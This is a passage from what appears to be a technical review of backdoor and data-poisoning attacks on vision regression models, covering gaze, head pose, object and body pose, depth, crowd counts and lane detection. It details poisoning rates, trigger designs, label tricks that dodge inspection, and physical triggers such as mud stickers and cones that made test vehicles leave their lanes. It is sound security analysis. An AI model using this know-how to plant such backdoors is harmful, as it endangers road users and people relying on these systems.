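| 1% | 1.67° to 1.72° | 0.50° | 0.65° | 4.13° |
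| 0.5% | 1.65° to 1.73° | 2.01° | 2.15° | 18.05° |
| 0.3% | 1.64° to 1.68° | 8.57° | 12.65° | 87.00° |
| 0.2% | 1.60° to 1.69° | 13.69° | 7.61° | 46.86° |
| 0.1% | 1.65° to 1.68° | 10.36° | 5.11° | 36.82° |

Poisoning more than 10% of the images raises the clean error and gains the attacker little. Poisoning 1%, or about 1,060 images, was enough for precise control with either trigger in the corner, and even 0.1%, or about 106 images, had a large effect. The errors appear to be averages over yaw, pitch and roll. A model that ignored the trigger would miss the target yaw by about 90°, which alone would add 30° to the average. An attack error of 5.11° therefore means the outputs moved most of the way to the target, whereas 36.82° probably means the attack failed completely.

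The results for the randomly placed checkerboard are the most relevant to a physical attack, because tape won't appear at exactly the same pixels in every image. That trigger had to be in about 2% of the images for precise control, and it stopped working below 1%. A single-pixel trigger would be unlikely to survive image compression or a slight movement of the camera, so it is of little use outside a computer. Coster notes that a physical trigger would have been a better test.

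The individual errors at low poisoning rates are not very reliable. The error for the checkerboard at a random place falls from 87° to 37° as the poisoning rate drops from 0.3% to 0.1%, although fewer poisoned images should not help the attacker. An average error of 87° over three angles is also far more than a model could produce by ignoring the trigger, so something probably went wrong in that training run or in the measurement. Coster's abstract gives the best result as about 0.5°, for the single pixel at 2%, but the table contains several lower errors. The choice of target may also have helped the attack. As Coster points out, few heads in the dataset are turned 90° to the side, and a more common pose might be harder for the network to associate with the trigger.

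Poisoning 50 images was not enough to control gaze estimates. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Models* reports an attack error of 35° when 50 of about 36,000 training images had an added sinusoid and the false label, against 0.44° when about 5% did. The target was an upward gaze, which no one in the dataset has. In the same thesis, the error at the 5% rate varied widely between trigger patterns. A triangular change in brightness with an amplitude of 40 gave an attack error of 1.60°, but a ramp with an amplitude of 15 gave 9.97°. An attacker who uses a faint or irregular trigger therefore needs to poison more images.

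### Correct labels and slightly altered ones

An attacker who adds photographs to a public collection would prefer to leave the labels correct, in case someone checks them. The most direct test of how much this weakens the attack is in the same gaze thesis. The target gaze was straight ahead, and the attacker added a sinusoid only to images in which the person was already looking almost exactly that way. One version of the attack left the labels of these images unchanged, and the other set them all to exactly zero. The window in the table is the largest yaw or pitch a chosen image could have.

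| Amplitude of the sinusoid | Window | Images poisoned | Attack error, labels set to zero | Attack error, labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9° | 1,068 | 5.21° | 12.88° |
| 10 | 2.9° | 1,068 | 2.56° | 10.22° |
| 20 | 2.9° | 1,068 | 2.72° | 10.09° |
| 15 | 2.3° | 641 | 5.97° | 14.16° |
| 15 | 1.7° | 363 | 11.94° | 14.33° |

With unchanged labels, the attack barely worked. Its error was 10° to 14°, only modestly below the 15.22° measured in the same experiment for a ramp trigger that the network had apparently not learned at all. Setting the labels to zero cut the error to a quarter in the best cases, although no label moved by more than 2.9° in either angle. A change of 2.9° is about as large as the error of a decent gaze model, and a person checking photographs by eye would not notice it.

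A likely explanation is the loss function. When the labels are correct, as in Gulyás's experiment, the network has no reason to learn the trigger. When every triggered image is labeled exactly zero, the trigger predicts the label better than the eyes do, because the estimate from the eyes is always off by a degree or two. Using the trigger then lowers the loss, though only slightly on each image. The thesis did not test this explanation.

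Gulyás found a difference in the same direction for head pose. In one experiment, Gulyás added a sinusoid to half of the images with all three angles between −15° and 15° and set their labels to zero. With three of the four sinusoids, the model gave a forward-facing output for 99.9% of triggered test images, compared with 54% for the attack that left the labels unchanged. The faintest sinusoid, with an amplitude of 5, reached 86%. The comparison is rough because the attack with unchanged labels used a ramp instead of a sinusoid and a narrower range of angles. The gaze experiment is better evidence because its two versions differ only in the labels.

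Du and colleagues also set the labels to exactly the target value in their "clean label" attack, which had the lowest attack error of their four, at 0.72°. The name is therefore misleading, because setting the labels is probably the most important part of the attack. A defender who checks labels only for large errors would miss this kind of poisoning. But measured gaze angles almost never repeat exactly, so a simple count of repeated labels would reveal a thousand images with the same one. An attacker could avoid this by adding a little noise to the labels, though nobody has measured how much noise the attack tolerates.

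### Facial landmarks and age

Facial landmarks are points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Face recognition software uses them to rotate and crop a face before comparing it with others. There is less evidence that backdoors can control landmark estimates than gaze or head pose estimates, but at least one attack has been demonstrated. In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that shifts the landmark coordinates a face detector outputs. Predicting these coordinates is a regression task, although the detector also classifies which parts of an image are faces.

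No one appears to have published an experiment with a backdoor in an age model that outputs a continuous number. The closest is in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), which attacked several kinds of model, including a classifier that sorts faces into age brackets. The attack makes this classifier choose a particular bracket.

The method is still relevant because the attacker needs only the finished model, not its original training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues chose neurons in the network and computed a patch that activates them strongly. They then generated training images from the model itself and retrained part of the network on these, with and without the patch. The experiment shows that a patch can override what a network has learned about the age of a face, but not that an attacker can make a model output 19 for a 16-year-old, because an age bracket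 is a much coarser target than an exact age.

The threat to age regression is therefore inferred from gaze and head pose. The inference is fairly strong when the age model is an ordinary deep regression model, because such a model has the same structure as those in the Delft experiments, often starts from the same pretrained network, and has one output to control instead of two or three. Age is also harder to estimate from a face than head pose, so the network predicts age on clean images much less precisely than it can predict a constant target. By the argument about labels above, the network should learn the trigger more readily as a result.

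The inference is weaker for age systems that are not pure regressors. Some make a series of yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the person is older than 20, 21 or 22, and combine them into an age. Others assign a probability to each age and take the probability-weighted average. In both designs, a backdoor has to change many outputs in a consistent way to produce a chosen age, and the experiments on gaze and head pose don't test how easily a network learns to do that.

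## Can object pose, body pose, depth and crowd counts be controlled?

Researchers have planted working backdoors in models that estimate object pose, body pose, depth and crowd counts, but the attacker's control over the output varies far more than the published success rates suggest. A gaze backdoor has to control only two angles, whereas object pose takes six numbers, body pose takes about thirty, and depth models and crowd counters output a map of values. These numbers also have to be consistent with each other, because a depth map that showed half a car would look like a fault.

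### Object pose

To pick up a box, a robot needs the box's position and orientation. Pose estimation represents these as a translation *t* and a rotation *R*, which map each point *x* of a 3D model of the box to *Rx* + *t* in the camera's coordinates.

*6DAttack* reports attacks on three networks that arrive at a pose in different ways. DenseFusion takes a colour image and a depth image and outputs the pose directly. PoseDiffusion also outputs a pose directly, but reaches it by removing noise step by step. PVNet looks for keypoints, which are fixed points on the object. At each visible pixel *p* of the object, it predicts the direction to keypoint *k*, whose position in the image is *c*ₖ:

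*v*ₖ(*p*) = (*c*ₖ − *p*) / ‖*c*ₖ − *p*‖

PVNet locates each keypoint by combining votes from the pixels. A geometric program, the perspective-n-point (PnP) solver, then computes the pose that would make the keypoints appear in those places. The solver isn't trained, so a backdoor in PVNet has to alter the pose by altering the predicted keypoints.

The triggers are three-dimensional objects: computer models of a mouse and a Rubik's cube, and a banana and a toy taken from the datasets. *6DAttack* argues that the many processing stages of a pose network distort a flat patch, whereas a solid object has its own pose and can look right from every viewpoint. This is plausible, but the paper reports no results for a flat patch. The attacker renders the object into existing photographs, alters the depth maps to match, and shifts the pose labels, or the keypoints for PVNet, by a fixed offset. The experiments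 used no physical triggers, and the paper does not give the size of the offset.

The main measure of error is ADD, the average distance between model points under two poses. For *m* points on the object, an estimated pose (*R̂*, *t̂*) and a reference pose (*R*, *t*), it is

ADD = (1/*m*) Σ ‖(*R̂x* + *t̂*) − (*Rx* + *t*)‖

An estimate counts as correct if ADD is less than a tenth of the object's diameter, which is 2 cm for an object 20 cm across. An estimate that is 3 cm too far to the left moves every point by 3 cm and fails. An estimate in the right place but rotated by 20° moves a point 5 cm from the axis by only 2 · 5 · sin 10° ≈ 1.7 cm, so it may well pass even though the error would matter to a gripper.

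On triggered images, the reference is the attacker's target pose. The table gives the share of images that pass the ADD test.

| Network and object (dataset) | Trigger | Clean, no attack | Clean, 10% poisoned | On target, 5% poisoned | On target, 10% poisoned | On target, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion, cracker box (YCB-Video) | Mouse | 100% | 100% | 56.23% | 92.82% | 96.47% |
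| DenseFusion, pitcher base (YCB-Video) | Banana | 99.85% | 100% | 66.22% | 91.85% | 91.28% |
| PoseDiffusion, apple (CO3D) | Rubik's cube | 71.79% | 72.53% | 70.79% | 70.91% | 72.77% |
| PVNet, can (LINEMOD) | Mouse | 54.39% | 41.84% | 8.37% | 12.13% | 18.01% |
| PVNet, cat (LINEMOD) | Toy | 38.13% | 54.03% | 20.78% | 36.13% | not reported |
| PVNet, cat (LINEMOD) | Mouse | 38.13% | 38.93% | 3.67% | 7.12% | 10.46% |
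| PVNet, cracker box (YCB-Video) | Rubik's cube | 53.92% | 47.93% | 29.75% | 32.25% | 37.50% |

The best result, 97.70%, was for DenseFusion on the cracker box with 15% of the training images poisoned. (The paper's text gives 97% for a 10% poisoning rate, but its table gives 92.82%.) PoseDiffusion predicted the attacker's pose about as often as it predicted the true pose on clean images, so the trigger worked as well as the model's accuracy allowed. That result covers only apples, one of the 50 categories in CO3D.

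*6DAttack* also reports an attack success rate, which counts a triggered image as a success if the pose error exceeds four thresholds at once: a tenth of the object's diameter in ADD, 5 cm in position, 5° in rotation and 5 pixels in the image. The wrong pose need not be the one the attacker chose. All 26 poisoned settings scored 100%, including the PVNet model that put only 3.67% of images on target. The trigger reliably ruins the estimate in all three networks, but the attacker could reliably choose the resulting pose only in DenseFusion and, within its ordinary accuracy, PoseDiffusion.

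PVNet's figures are low partly because ADD is a strict test. For the can at 20% poisoning, 67% of outputs were within 5 pixels of the target in the image and 56% were within 5 cm and 5°, but only 18% passed ADD. The solver may also lower the figures. If an attacker shifts all the keypoints by the same number of pixels, there may be no rigid pose that fits the shifted points exactly, so the solver returns one that fits them approximately. *6DAttack* acknowledges that its simple offsets cause this kind of distortion.

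The effect on PVNet's clean accuracy is unclear. With the can, the share of correct clean poses fell from 54% to 18% at a poisoning rate of 15%, but with the cat and the toy trigger it rose from 38% to 54% at a rate of 10%. A backdoor is unlikely to improve a model that much, so results probably vary a lot between training runs. DenseFusion's ADD scores hardly changed, but the share of cracker box poses within 5 cm and 5° of the true pose fell from 100% to 81% at the highest poisoning rate. A buyer who used that measure might notice the drop.

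DenseFusion's results also show that a network can learn to shift its answer by a precise offset, although it must still locate the object first.

### Body pose

A body pose model outputs a position for every keypoint, 17 of them in the COCO dataset, and cannot indicate that no person is present. An attacker who wants to hide a person must therefore find a set of positions that other software would not recognize as a person. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tried several such sets in *Invisibility Cloak*.

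In a regression model such as DeepPose, which outputs the 34 keypoint coordinates directly, the attackers labelled every keypoint of a poisoned image with the same point in the middle of the picture, so the predicted pose shrinks to a dot. Most later models, including ChainedPredictions and HRNet, instead produce a heatmap for each keypoint, which is a grid in which each cell holds the likelihood that the keypoint is there. The software picks the cell with the highest value. With these models, the attacker can also label every heatmap as zero everywhere, as if nobody were in the image. But the software still has to pick a cell, and in an all-zero grid it picks one in the corner, so the pose shrinks to a dot there.

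Zhang and colleagues made their most effective label from landscape photographs without people. A clean model given these photographs still returned skeletons, with similar odd proportions each time. They averaged the skeletons and used the result as the label, which works for both kinds of model. For comparison, they tried a label copied from another person's picture, which moves the joints but leaves a person in the output.

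The trigger was a red square of 16 by 16 pixels, digitally added to the middle of a 256 by 256 image. Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 100 images, which is 0.08% of COCO, 0.4% of MPII and 0.5% of CrowdPose. Neither poisoning more images nor enlarging the square improved the attack much. Red worked better than green or blue, and black and white worked worst, probably because small black and white areas are common in photographs.

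To score the attack, Zhang and colleagues treated the attacker's label as the correct answer and applied each dataset's usual accuracy measure. For COCO this is average precision, which combines results over ten tolerances, from loose to strict. They show the attack scores only in charts. In tests on DeepPose, ChainedPredictions and HRNet, the landscape label scored highest, followed by the single point, empty heatmaps (which DeepPose cannot use) and the copied pose. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

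With the landscape label, DeepPose scored higher on triggered images than an unattacked model did on clean ones (50.1%). As with gaze, the network reproduced a constant output more precisely than it estimated a real person's pose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean training also helps this attack, because the landscape label resembles what the network already outputs when it finds no one.

They also conclude that more accurate models are less vulnerable, but their comparison of three models is weak evidence for a general rule. DeepPose, ChainedPredictions and HRNet scored 50.1%, 61.0% and 75.8% on clean COCO images, and the attack worked best on DeepPose and worst on HRNet. However, they divide the attack score by the clean score to measure vulnerability, which makes a more accurate model look safer even if the attack score is the same. They also tested the attack on HRNet with a different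 dataset and accuracy measure from the other two.

Whether the person really vanishes depends on the program that receives the keypoints. That program could easily ignore a dot, but it could also easily flag it as a fault. A landscape skeleton is less conspicuous, but it hides a person only if the program already discards the skeletons the model produces for empty scenes. Zhang and colleagues did not connect a model to such a program. They also tested DEKR, a network that finds several people at once, but aimed to make everyone in the picture vanish together. Removing one chosen person from a group remains untested.

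### A distance for every pixel

In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set out to remove one vehicle from a depth model's output map and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The simplest backdoor would give every triggered image the same depth map, but this would be easy to spot on a moving car because the map would stay fixed while the road changed.

They started from KITTI, a set of driving images with measured distances, and added a car driving ahead of the camera to each image. On the poisoned images, they pasted a white patch on this car. They then used a segmentation model, which assigns pixels to objects, to outline the car, and set the depth inside the outline to zero. A depth completion model, which estimates missing distances from those around them, repaired the depth map. It is unclear whether this replaced the zeros on the car. The overview describes completing the whole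 map, but the formula keeps the zeros and fills in only the area around the car. If the zeros remain, a system that took them literally would place an obstacle right at the camera.

The patch measured 40 by 40 pixels, and the poisoning rate was 10%. To prepare the patch for real use, Guo and colleagues rotated, recoloured, resized and moved it in the training images and added simulated frost, fog and snow. They compared it with a plain patch that used the same altered depth maps but none of these variations. The table gives the share of pixels in the target area whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, so a low share means the attack worked.

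| Network | Plain patch, unchanged images | Varied patch, unchanged images | Plain patch, simulated snow | Varied patch, simulated snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | 37.8% | 27.4% | 88.4% | 34.2% |
| DCDepth | 35.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% | 38.9% |
| IEBins | 20.8% | 19.9% | 74.5% | 30.1% |
| NeWCRFs | 16.9% | 16.7% | 73.4% | 19.8% |

On unchanged images, the plain patch was nearly as effective as the varied one on three of the four networks. In snow, the plain patch mostly failed, while the varied one still worked. The test used the same kinds of simulated weather as training, so the results do not show how well the backdoor works in conditions the attacker did not foresee. Like the 100% in *6DAttack*, the measure counts wrong outputs without checking that they match the attacker's target, so the evidence that the car vanished, rather than appearing at another distance, comes from sample pictures.

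The effect on clean images is small by the measure in the table, as Guo and colleagues say. The share of correct pixels over the whole image fell by at most one percentage point. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, rose by 37% for BTS, 38% for DCDepth, 50% for IEBins and 60% for NeWCRFs. A developer who knew what error to expect from one of these networks could notice such an increase. The plain patch raised the error by 3% to 18%, so much of the larger increase probably comes from the variations that make the trigger robust.

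For the physical test, the researchers printed the patch and fixed it to the back of a real car. Printing changes colours, so they first printed a white patch, photographed it, used the photographed colour for the next print and repeated this several times. They had no measured distance to the car, so they compared each model's estimate with and without the patch. The difference was 10.23 for BTS, 11.46 for DCDepth, 12.34 for IEBins and 13.86 for NeWCRFs. With simulated weather added to the photographs, the difference ranged from 6.63 to 12.56.

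The paper does not state the unit of these numbers, the distance to the car or the number of scenes. If the unit is metres, a shift of ten could turn 5 m into 15 m or 50 m into 60 m, which are very different errors for a driver. The test shows that a printed patch can activate a backdoor learned from edited images, as the white tape did for gaze, but the paper gives too little detail to tell how often this happens or from how far away.

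### Depth from several photographs

Some networks estimate depth by comparing photographs taken from different positions. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GhostSplat*, attacked networks that build a 3D scene from a few such photographs. For a pixel *p*, the network tries out a range of depths *d*. Each depth implies a place where the same point should appear in another photograph, and the network gives the match a score *C*(*p*, *d*). The estimate is a weighted average:

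depth(*p*) = Σ softmax(*C*(*p*, *d*)/*λ*) · *d*

The softmax supplies the weights, and *λ* sets how strongly the best match dominates. Gao and colleagues assume that a trigger of strength *ε* raises the score of the attacker's depth *d*\*, relative to the true depth, by *Gε*, where *G* is a gain the network acquires in training. The false depth then overtakes the true one when

*Gε* ≥ *C*(*p*, *d*_true) − *C*(*p*, *d*\*)

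Training can raise *G*, so the trigger can be faint as long as the network still works on clean images. At the threshold, the true and false depths have equal weight. If they are 10 m and 4 m and there is no other good match, the output would be 7 m. A trigger that only just works could therefore produce a depth that is neither the true one nor the one the attacker chose.

The trigger in the experiments was a faint wave pattern added to every input image. An amplitude of 1% of the brightness range was enough to make the attacker's change, such as a new object or a hole where an object had been, appear in the reconstructed scene 91% of the time. In the strongest settings, insertion succeeded in 96% of cases and deletion in 100%, on scenes the attacker had not used in training.

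However, the attack failed when 5 to 10% of the training data was poisoned and worked at 25%. A supplier of finished models could poison that much data more easily than someone who slips images into a public dataset. The attacker must also add the pattern to the image files the model receives in use, and Gao and colleagues did not test a physical trigger. The false content must also make sense in three dimensions. When Gao and colleagues placed it at the same pixel position in every view, which would be impossible for a single real object, the network did not learn the backdoor.

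Other recent attacks on depth and localisation need no access to training. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), scratches on a camera lens distort the light from bright spots on a vehicle and change its estimated distance. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a printable patch designed to maximise the error in a stereo model's depth estimate for the area the patch covers. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) covers attacks on robots that find their position by matching camera images to stored ones. These attacks show that depth and position estimates can go wrong, but they are not evidence that a backdoor in a stereo or localisation model would work.

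### Crowd counts

The earliest of these attacks on a map of outputs is *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which planted backdoors in five counting networks. These networks output a density map. In the training maps, each head is marked by a small, smooth blob whose values add up to 1, so the sum of the whole map is the number of people.

The attacker's target is the true count multiplied by a set factor. For factors below 1, Sun and colleagues deleted heads at random from the labels. For 1.2 and 1.5, they added heads near existing ones, and for 2 and 3 they multiplied the density map itself. The table gives the average ratio of estimated to true count on triggered street scenes from Shanghai, with 10% of the training images poisoned. (The paper's formula for this ratio also divides by the target factor, but the figures only make sense without that step.)

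| Target factor | CSRnet | BayesianCC | CAN | SFAnet | KDMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.56 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 2.48 |
| No backdoor | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

For a crowd of 500 people, CSRnet's average ratio corresponds to an estimate of about 120 when the target factor is 0.2 and about 1,270 when it is 3. On clean images, the backdoored models' ratios mostly stayed within a few per cent of those for unattacked models, although SFAnet overcounted by 23% when the target factor was 3.

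In the last row, the trigger was a picture of rain blended over the entire image, and rain alone changes the count. CSRnet without a backdoor overcounted by 25% on the rainy images. The backdoored version with a target of 1.2 overcounted by only 13%, so that result isn't evidence that the attack controlled the count. The larger shifts are well beyond what rain causes by itself.

Most outputs fall between the true count and the target. With a factor of 0.2, CSRnet's ratio was 0.33 when 5% of the images were poisoned and 0.22 when 20% were. Squared loss, which Sun and colleagues use in their description of training, would produce this pattern if the network could not fully distinguish triggered images from clean ones. But BayesianCC's ratio fell below the target, to 0.16. The ratios are also averages over many images, so we cannot tell from them whether every count stayed slightly above the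 target or a few images kept their true count.

Small patches of 5 by 5 pixels hardly changed the density map, even with 20% of the images poisoned. In tests with a snow pattern, the attack worked better the more of the image it covered. Sun and colleagues explain that a small trigger affects only the density near it. If the trigger resembles weather, real rain might set off the backdoor when the attacker doesn't want it to. Sun and colleagues suggest that such triggers would be easy to simulate in the real world, but they tested only edited images.

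### The four attacks compared

| Attack | Target output | Training data altered | Trigger | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object pose, *6DAttack* | True pose plus a fixed offset | 5% to 20% | Rendered 3D object | None |
| Body pose, Zhang and colleagues | The same non-human set of keypoints for everyone | 100 images, 0.08% to 0.5% | Small red square | None |
| Depth, Guo and colleagues | Depth map without the marked car | 10% in the main tests | White patch on the car | Printed patch on a real car |
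| Crowd count, Sun and colleagues | True count times a set factor | 5% to 20% | Rain over the whole image | None |

The body pose attack needed by far the least data and is the only one with a constant target. In the other three, the network's output must still depend on the scene but change in a particular way, which is probably harder to learn from a few examples. The comparison can't prove this, because the networks, triggers and measures of success all differ, and *6DAttack* did not test fewer than 5% of the images.

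The share of the image that a trigger must cover seems to depend on how the model computes its output. DeepPose computes all its coordinates from the whole image, so a small square can move every joint. A crowd counter computes each part of its map mainly from nearby pixels, so a patch in one corner has little effect on the rest. The depth attack falls between the two, because its patch changes the estimated depth of a whole car but not of the road beside it.

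Object pose would be the easiest untested case to try with a physical trigger, because an experimenter could put a real banana next to the pitcher and check whether the estimated pose changes.

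## Can a hidden trigger change a vehicle's steering?

Researchers have used hidden triggers to drive a simulated car off its track and small real vehicles out of their lanes. The real vehicles used lane detectors, which output the position of the lane markings, and a separate program did the steering. Backdoor studies of models that output the steering angle itself are rare, and the two clearest examples date from 2018 and 2020.

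### A billboard in a driving simulator

Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), attacked a driving network as well as the age classifier described earlier. The network drives a car in a simulator from the online school Udacity and outputs a wheel position between −1 and 1 based on the view of the road. The trigger was a roadside billboard with a special image. The researchers retrained the network to turn slightly right when the billboard was in view, then put the billboard in several places in the simulated world.

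Without the billboard, the squared steering error was 0.018, the same as for the original network. With the billboard in sight, it was 0.393. Liu and colleagues call this a sum of squared errors but don't say how many images it covers. If it is an average per image, the typical error rose from about 0.13 to 0.63, which would mean a much sharper turn than the slight one they describe.

On a normal run, the car stayed on the track. On the run with billboards, it turned right when they came into view and eventually left the track. The paper shows snapshots of both runs but doesn't report how many others there were or how the original network reacted to the billboard. An unfamiliar sign might disturb any driving network a little, though probably not enough to raise the error twentyfold.

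### A steering network on recorded images

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates an attack that plants a backdoor without touching the victim's training data. An attacker who has already broken into the computer running the network overwrites some of the network's weights in memory. Inspecting the model before installation would not reveal the backdoor, because it isn't there yet. The attacker finds the new weights in advance by retraining a copy of the network on ordinary images and on duplicates that carry the trigger and the target label.

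The driving network was a version of DAVE-2, which NVIDIA engineers designed to steer directly from camera images. Costales and colleagues used Udacity's recordings of real daytime drives, with 33,808 images for training and 5,614 for testing. The trigger covered 64 pixels in the upper left of a 100 by 100 image and was meant to cause a right turn of 0.8 radians, or about 46°. Changing ten weights in each of ten layers, about 100 of the network's 2.1 million, raised the success rate from 33% to 99.7%. The attack also worked when the attacker had only 1% of the training images, although it then changed up to 1,000 weights per layer.

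The unmodified network already had a 33% success rate on triggered images because the 30° tolerance meant that any output between about 16° and 76° to the right counted as a success. The result shows that the trigger reliably produces a right turn, but not that the attacker can choose its angle.

The same tolerance weakens the test on clean images. A network that was wrong by 25° on every image would score 100%. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly after the attack, from 98.05% to between 98.62% and 100%, but Costales and colleagues saw the same rise when they retrained on clean images alone.

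Later work has mostly studied other parts of the driving system. The survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists one backdoor study, from 2018, that used a driving simulator. The other attacks it lists concern traffic signs, traffic lights and the 3D point clouds that laser scanners produce.

### Recorded images and a moving car

Costales and colleagues tested single frames, whereas Liu and colleagues also let the network drive. Engineers call a test on recorded images open-loop and a test in which the model controls the car closed-loop. Let *s*ₜ be the car's position and heading at time *t*, *c*(*s*ₜ) the camera image from there, and *f* the steering model. In an open-loop test, a human driver has already determined every *s*ₜ, and the tester compares *f*(*c*(*s*ₜ)) with the angle the human chose. In a closed-loop test, the model's own output determines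 where the car goes next:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *f*(*c*(*s*ₜ)))

Here *F* describes how the car moves. If the model steers wrongly in one frame, the next image shows the road from a different place.

This feedback can strengthen an attack. Careful human driving provides few training images from the edge of a lane, so a model trained on it may steer badly once a trigger has moved the car there, even after the trigger is out of view. Feedback can also weaken an attack, because a model that still works on clean images may steer back to the centre after the car passes the trigger. The car's motion also changes how large the trigger appears and how long it stays in view. The size of the error on single frames therefore doesn't prove whether a car would leave the road.

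### Attacks that leave the training alone

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) also shows that small image changes can disturb steering models built for a Udacity competition, but it involves no backdoor. The attacker takes an honestly trained network and computes a faint perturbation *σ* for an image *x* whose true steering angle is *y*, by minimising

‖*σ*‖₂ − *c* · (*f*(*x* + *σ*) − *y*)²

where the constant *c* (unrelated to the camera function above) sets how much a large steering error counts against a visible change. The formula rewards an error in either direction, so the attacker doesn't choose a particular angle. The perturbation is also specific to one image. To use it on a moving car, the attacker would have to alter the camera's images as they arrive, whereas a backdoor can respond to a billboard that someone put up the day before.

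### Traffic cones and lane detectors

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as their trigger, one upright and the other lying beside it, in the next lane and close to the lane marking. They found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets, so it was unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident.

The attack targeted four lane-detection networks, not all of which are regression models. PolyLaneNet is the closest to one, because it outputs the coefficients of a curve for each lane marking. LaneATT starts from preset lines and adjusts them, UltraFast picks a position in each row of the image, and SCNN decides whether each pixel belongs to a marking. The attacker added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images and redrew the lane in those images in the wrong direction.

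Han and colleagues measured the result as a rotation angle. They drew one line from the car to the far end of the true lane and another to the far end of the predicted lane, and took the angle between them. The table gives the average angle over 50 test images with cones.

| Network | No backdoor | 20 images poisoned (0.6%) | 100 images poisoned (2.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
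| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Poisoning 20 images had nearly the full effect on three of the four networks. On images without cones, the backdoored networks were about as accurate as the clean ones. The rotation angle measures how far the output was from the true lane, so it doesn't show how close the output came to the attacker's lane. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96%, but the main results are angles, with no threshold for what counts as success.

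A second version of the attack leaves the labels looking correct. Most vision software shrinks images before training, and an attacker who knows the shrinking method can prepare a photograph whose content changes when it is shrunk. An inspector sees a correctly labelled road that bends right, but the network receives a road that bends left, with cones on it and the same rightward label. The average rotation on triggered images was 21° to 35°. This attack avoids the weakness of the correctly labelled attacks on gaze and head pose, because the label is wrong for the image the network receives.

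Han and colleagues also tested the attack outdoors with two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. With the cones in place, the smaller vehicle's SCNN detector misidentified a right turn as a left turn, and the vehicle turned left and hit the roadside trees. This shows that the attack can work in a closed loop with a real camera, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs or how often the attack failed.

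### Mud as a trigger

The cones must look right from a moving car. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the group that attacked body pose) found that a cone trigger often failed when the scene changed. Their own trigger is a loose cluster of brown pixels that looks like mud and changes shape and position from image to image. They also trained a second network to produce versions of the mud as it would look in different light and weather.

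In the main test, the attack was meant to shift every lane marking by 60 pixels, and the success rate is the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the shifted position. The table gives the results for LaneATT, with 10% of the training images poisoned.

| Test images | Cone trigger | Mud trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Trigger moved | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Different viewpoint | 64.1% | 94.4% |
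| Sunlight | 51.4% | 92.0% |
| Shadow | 52.4% | 94.1% |
| Rain | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| Snow | 60.3% | 92.4% |

The cone attack is weaker than these percentages suggest, because a failed attack seems to score about 53% by this measure. On PolyLaneNet, a white square in the corner scored between 52.6% and 52.9% in all nine conditions, including the unchanged images, where it should have worked best. Failed attacks probably score this high because many points in the labels represent rows where no marking is visible, and these points still match after the shift. If a score near 53% does mean failure, the cones had almost no effect in sunlight or shadow.

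Zhang and colleagues then ran the best-documented physical test of the attacks on driving. A LaneATT network with the mud backdoor steered a Jetbot, a small robot car, along a straight stretch of indoor model road at 1 km/h. They put printed mud stickers on the road or dirtied up to 10% of the camera lens, and counted the attack as successful if the car left its lane. They did 20 runs for each combination.

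| Camera and light | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, normal light | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down 30°, normal light | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

In total, the car left its lane in 4 of 60 runs on the clean road, 55 of 60 with stickers and 49 of 60 with a dirty lens. This is a large effect in a closed loop, but the test included no runs with an unattacked network. A dirty lens hides part of the road and could also cause errors in a lane detector that has no backdoor, so some of the failures may be unrelated to the backdoor. A robot at walking pace or slower also has much more time to correct its steering than a car on a motorway, and nobody has repeated the test at higher speeds.

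Mud is also a less selective trigger than two carefully placed cones. Any suitable patch of dirt could activate the backdoor, which helps an attacker who wants accidents at unpredictable times. But the developer's test drives might also activate it, and those failures would suggest a problem with the model.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to add mud or a cone to training photographs where the network is most sensitive, which looks more natural than a pasted trigger. In a physical test with two types of cone, they took 100 photographs on closed roads by day and night and reported a 57% success rate. They used the same 20-pixel measure but gave no figure for an unattacked network, so it is unclear how much of the 57% is due to the backdoor. With simulated rain, blur or objects in the way, the rate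 fell to 45–49%. They did not report a driving test.

### Models that plan a path

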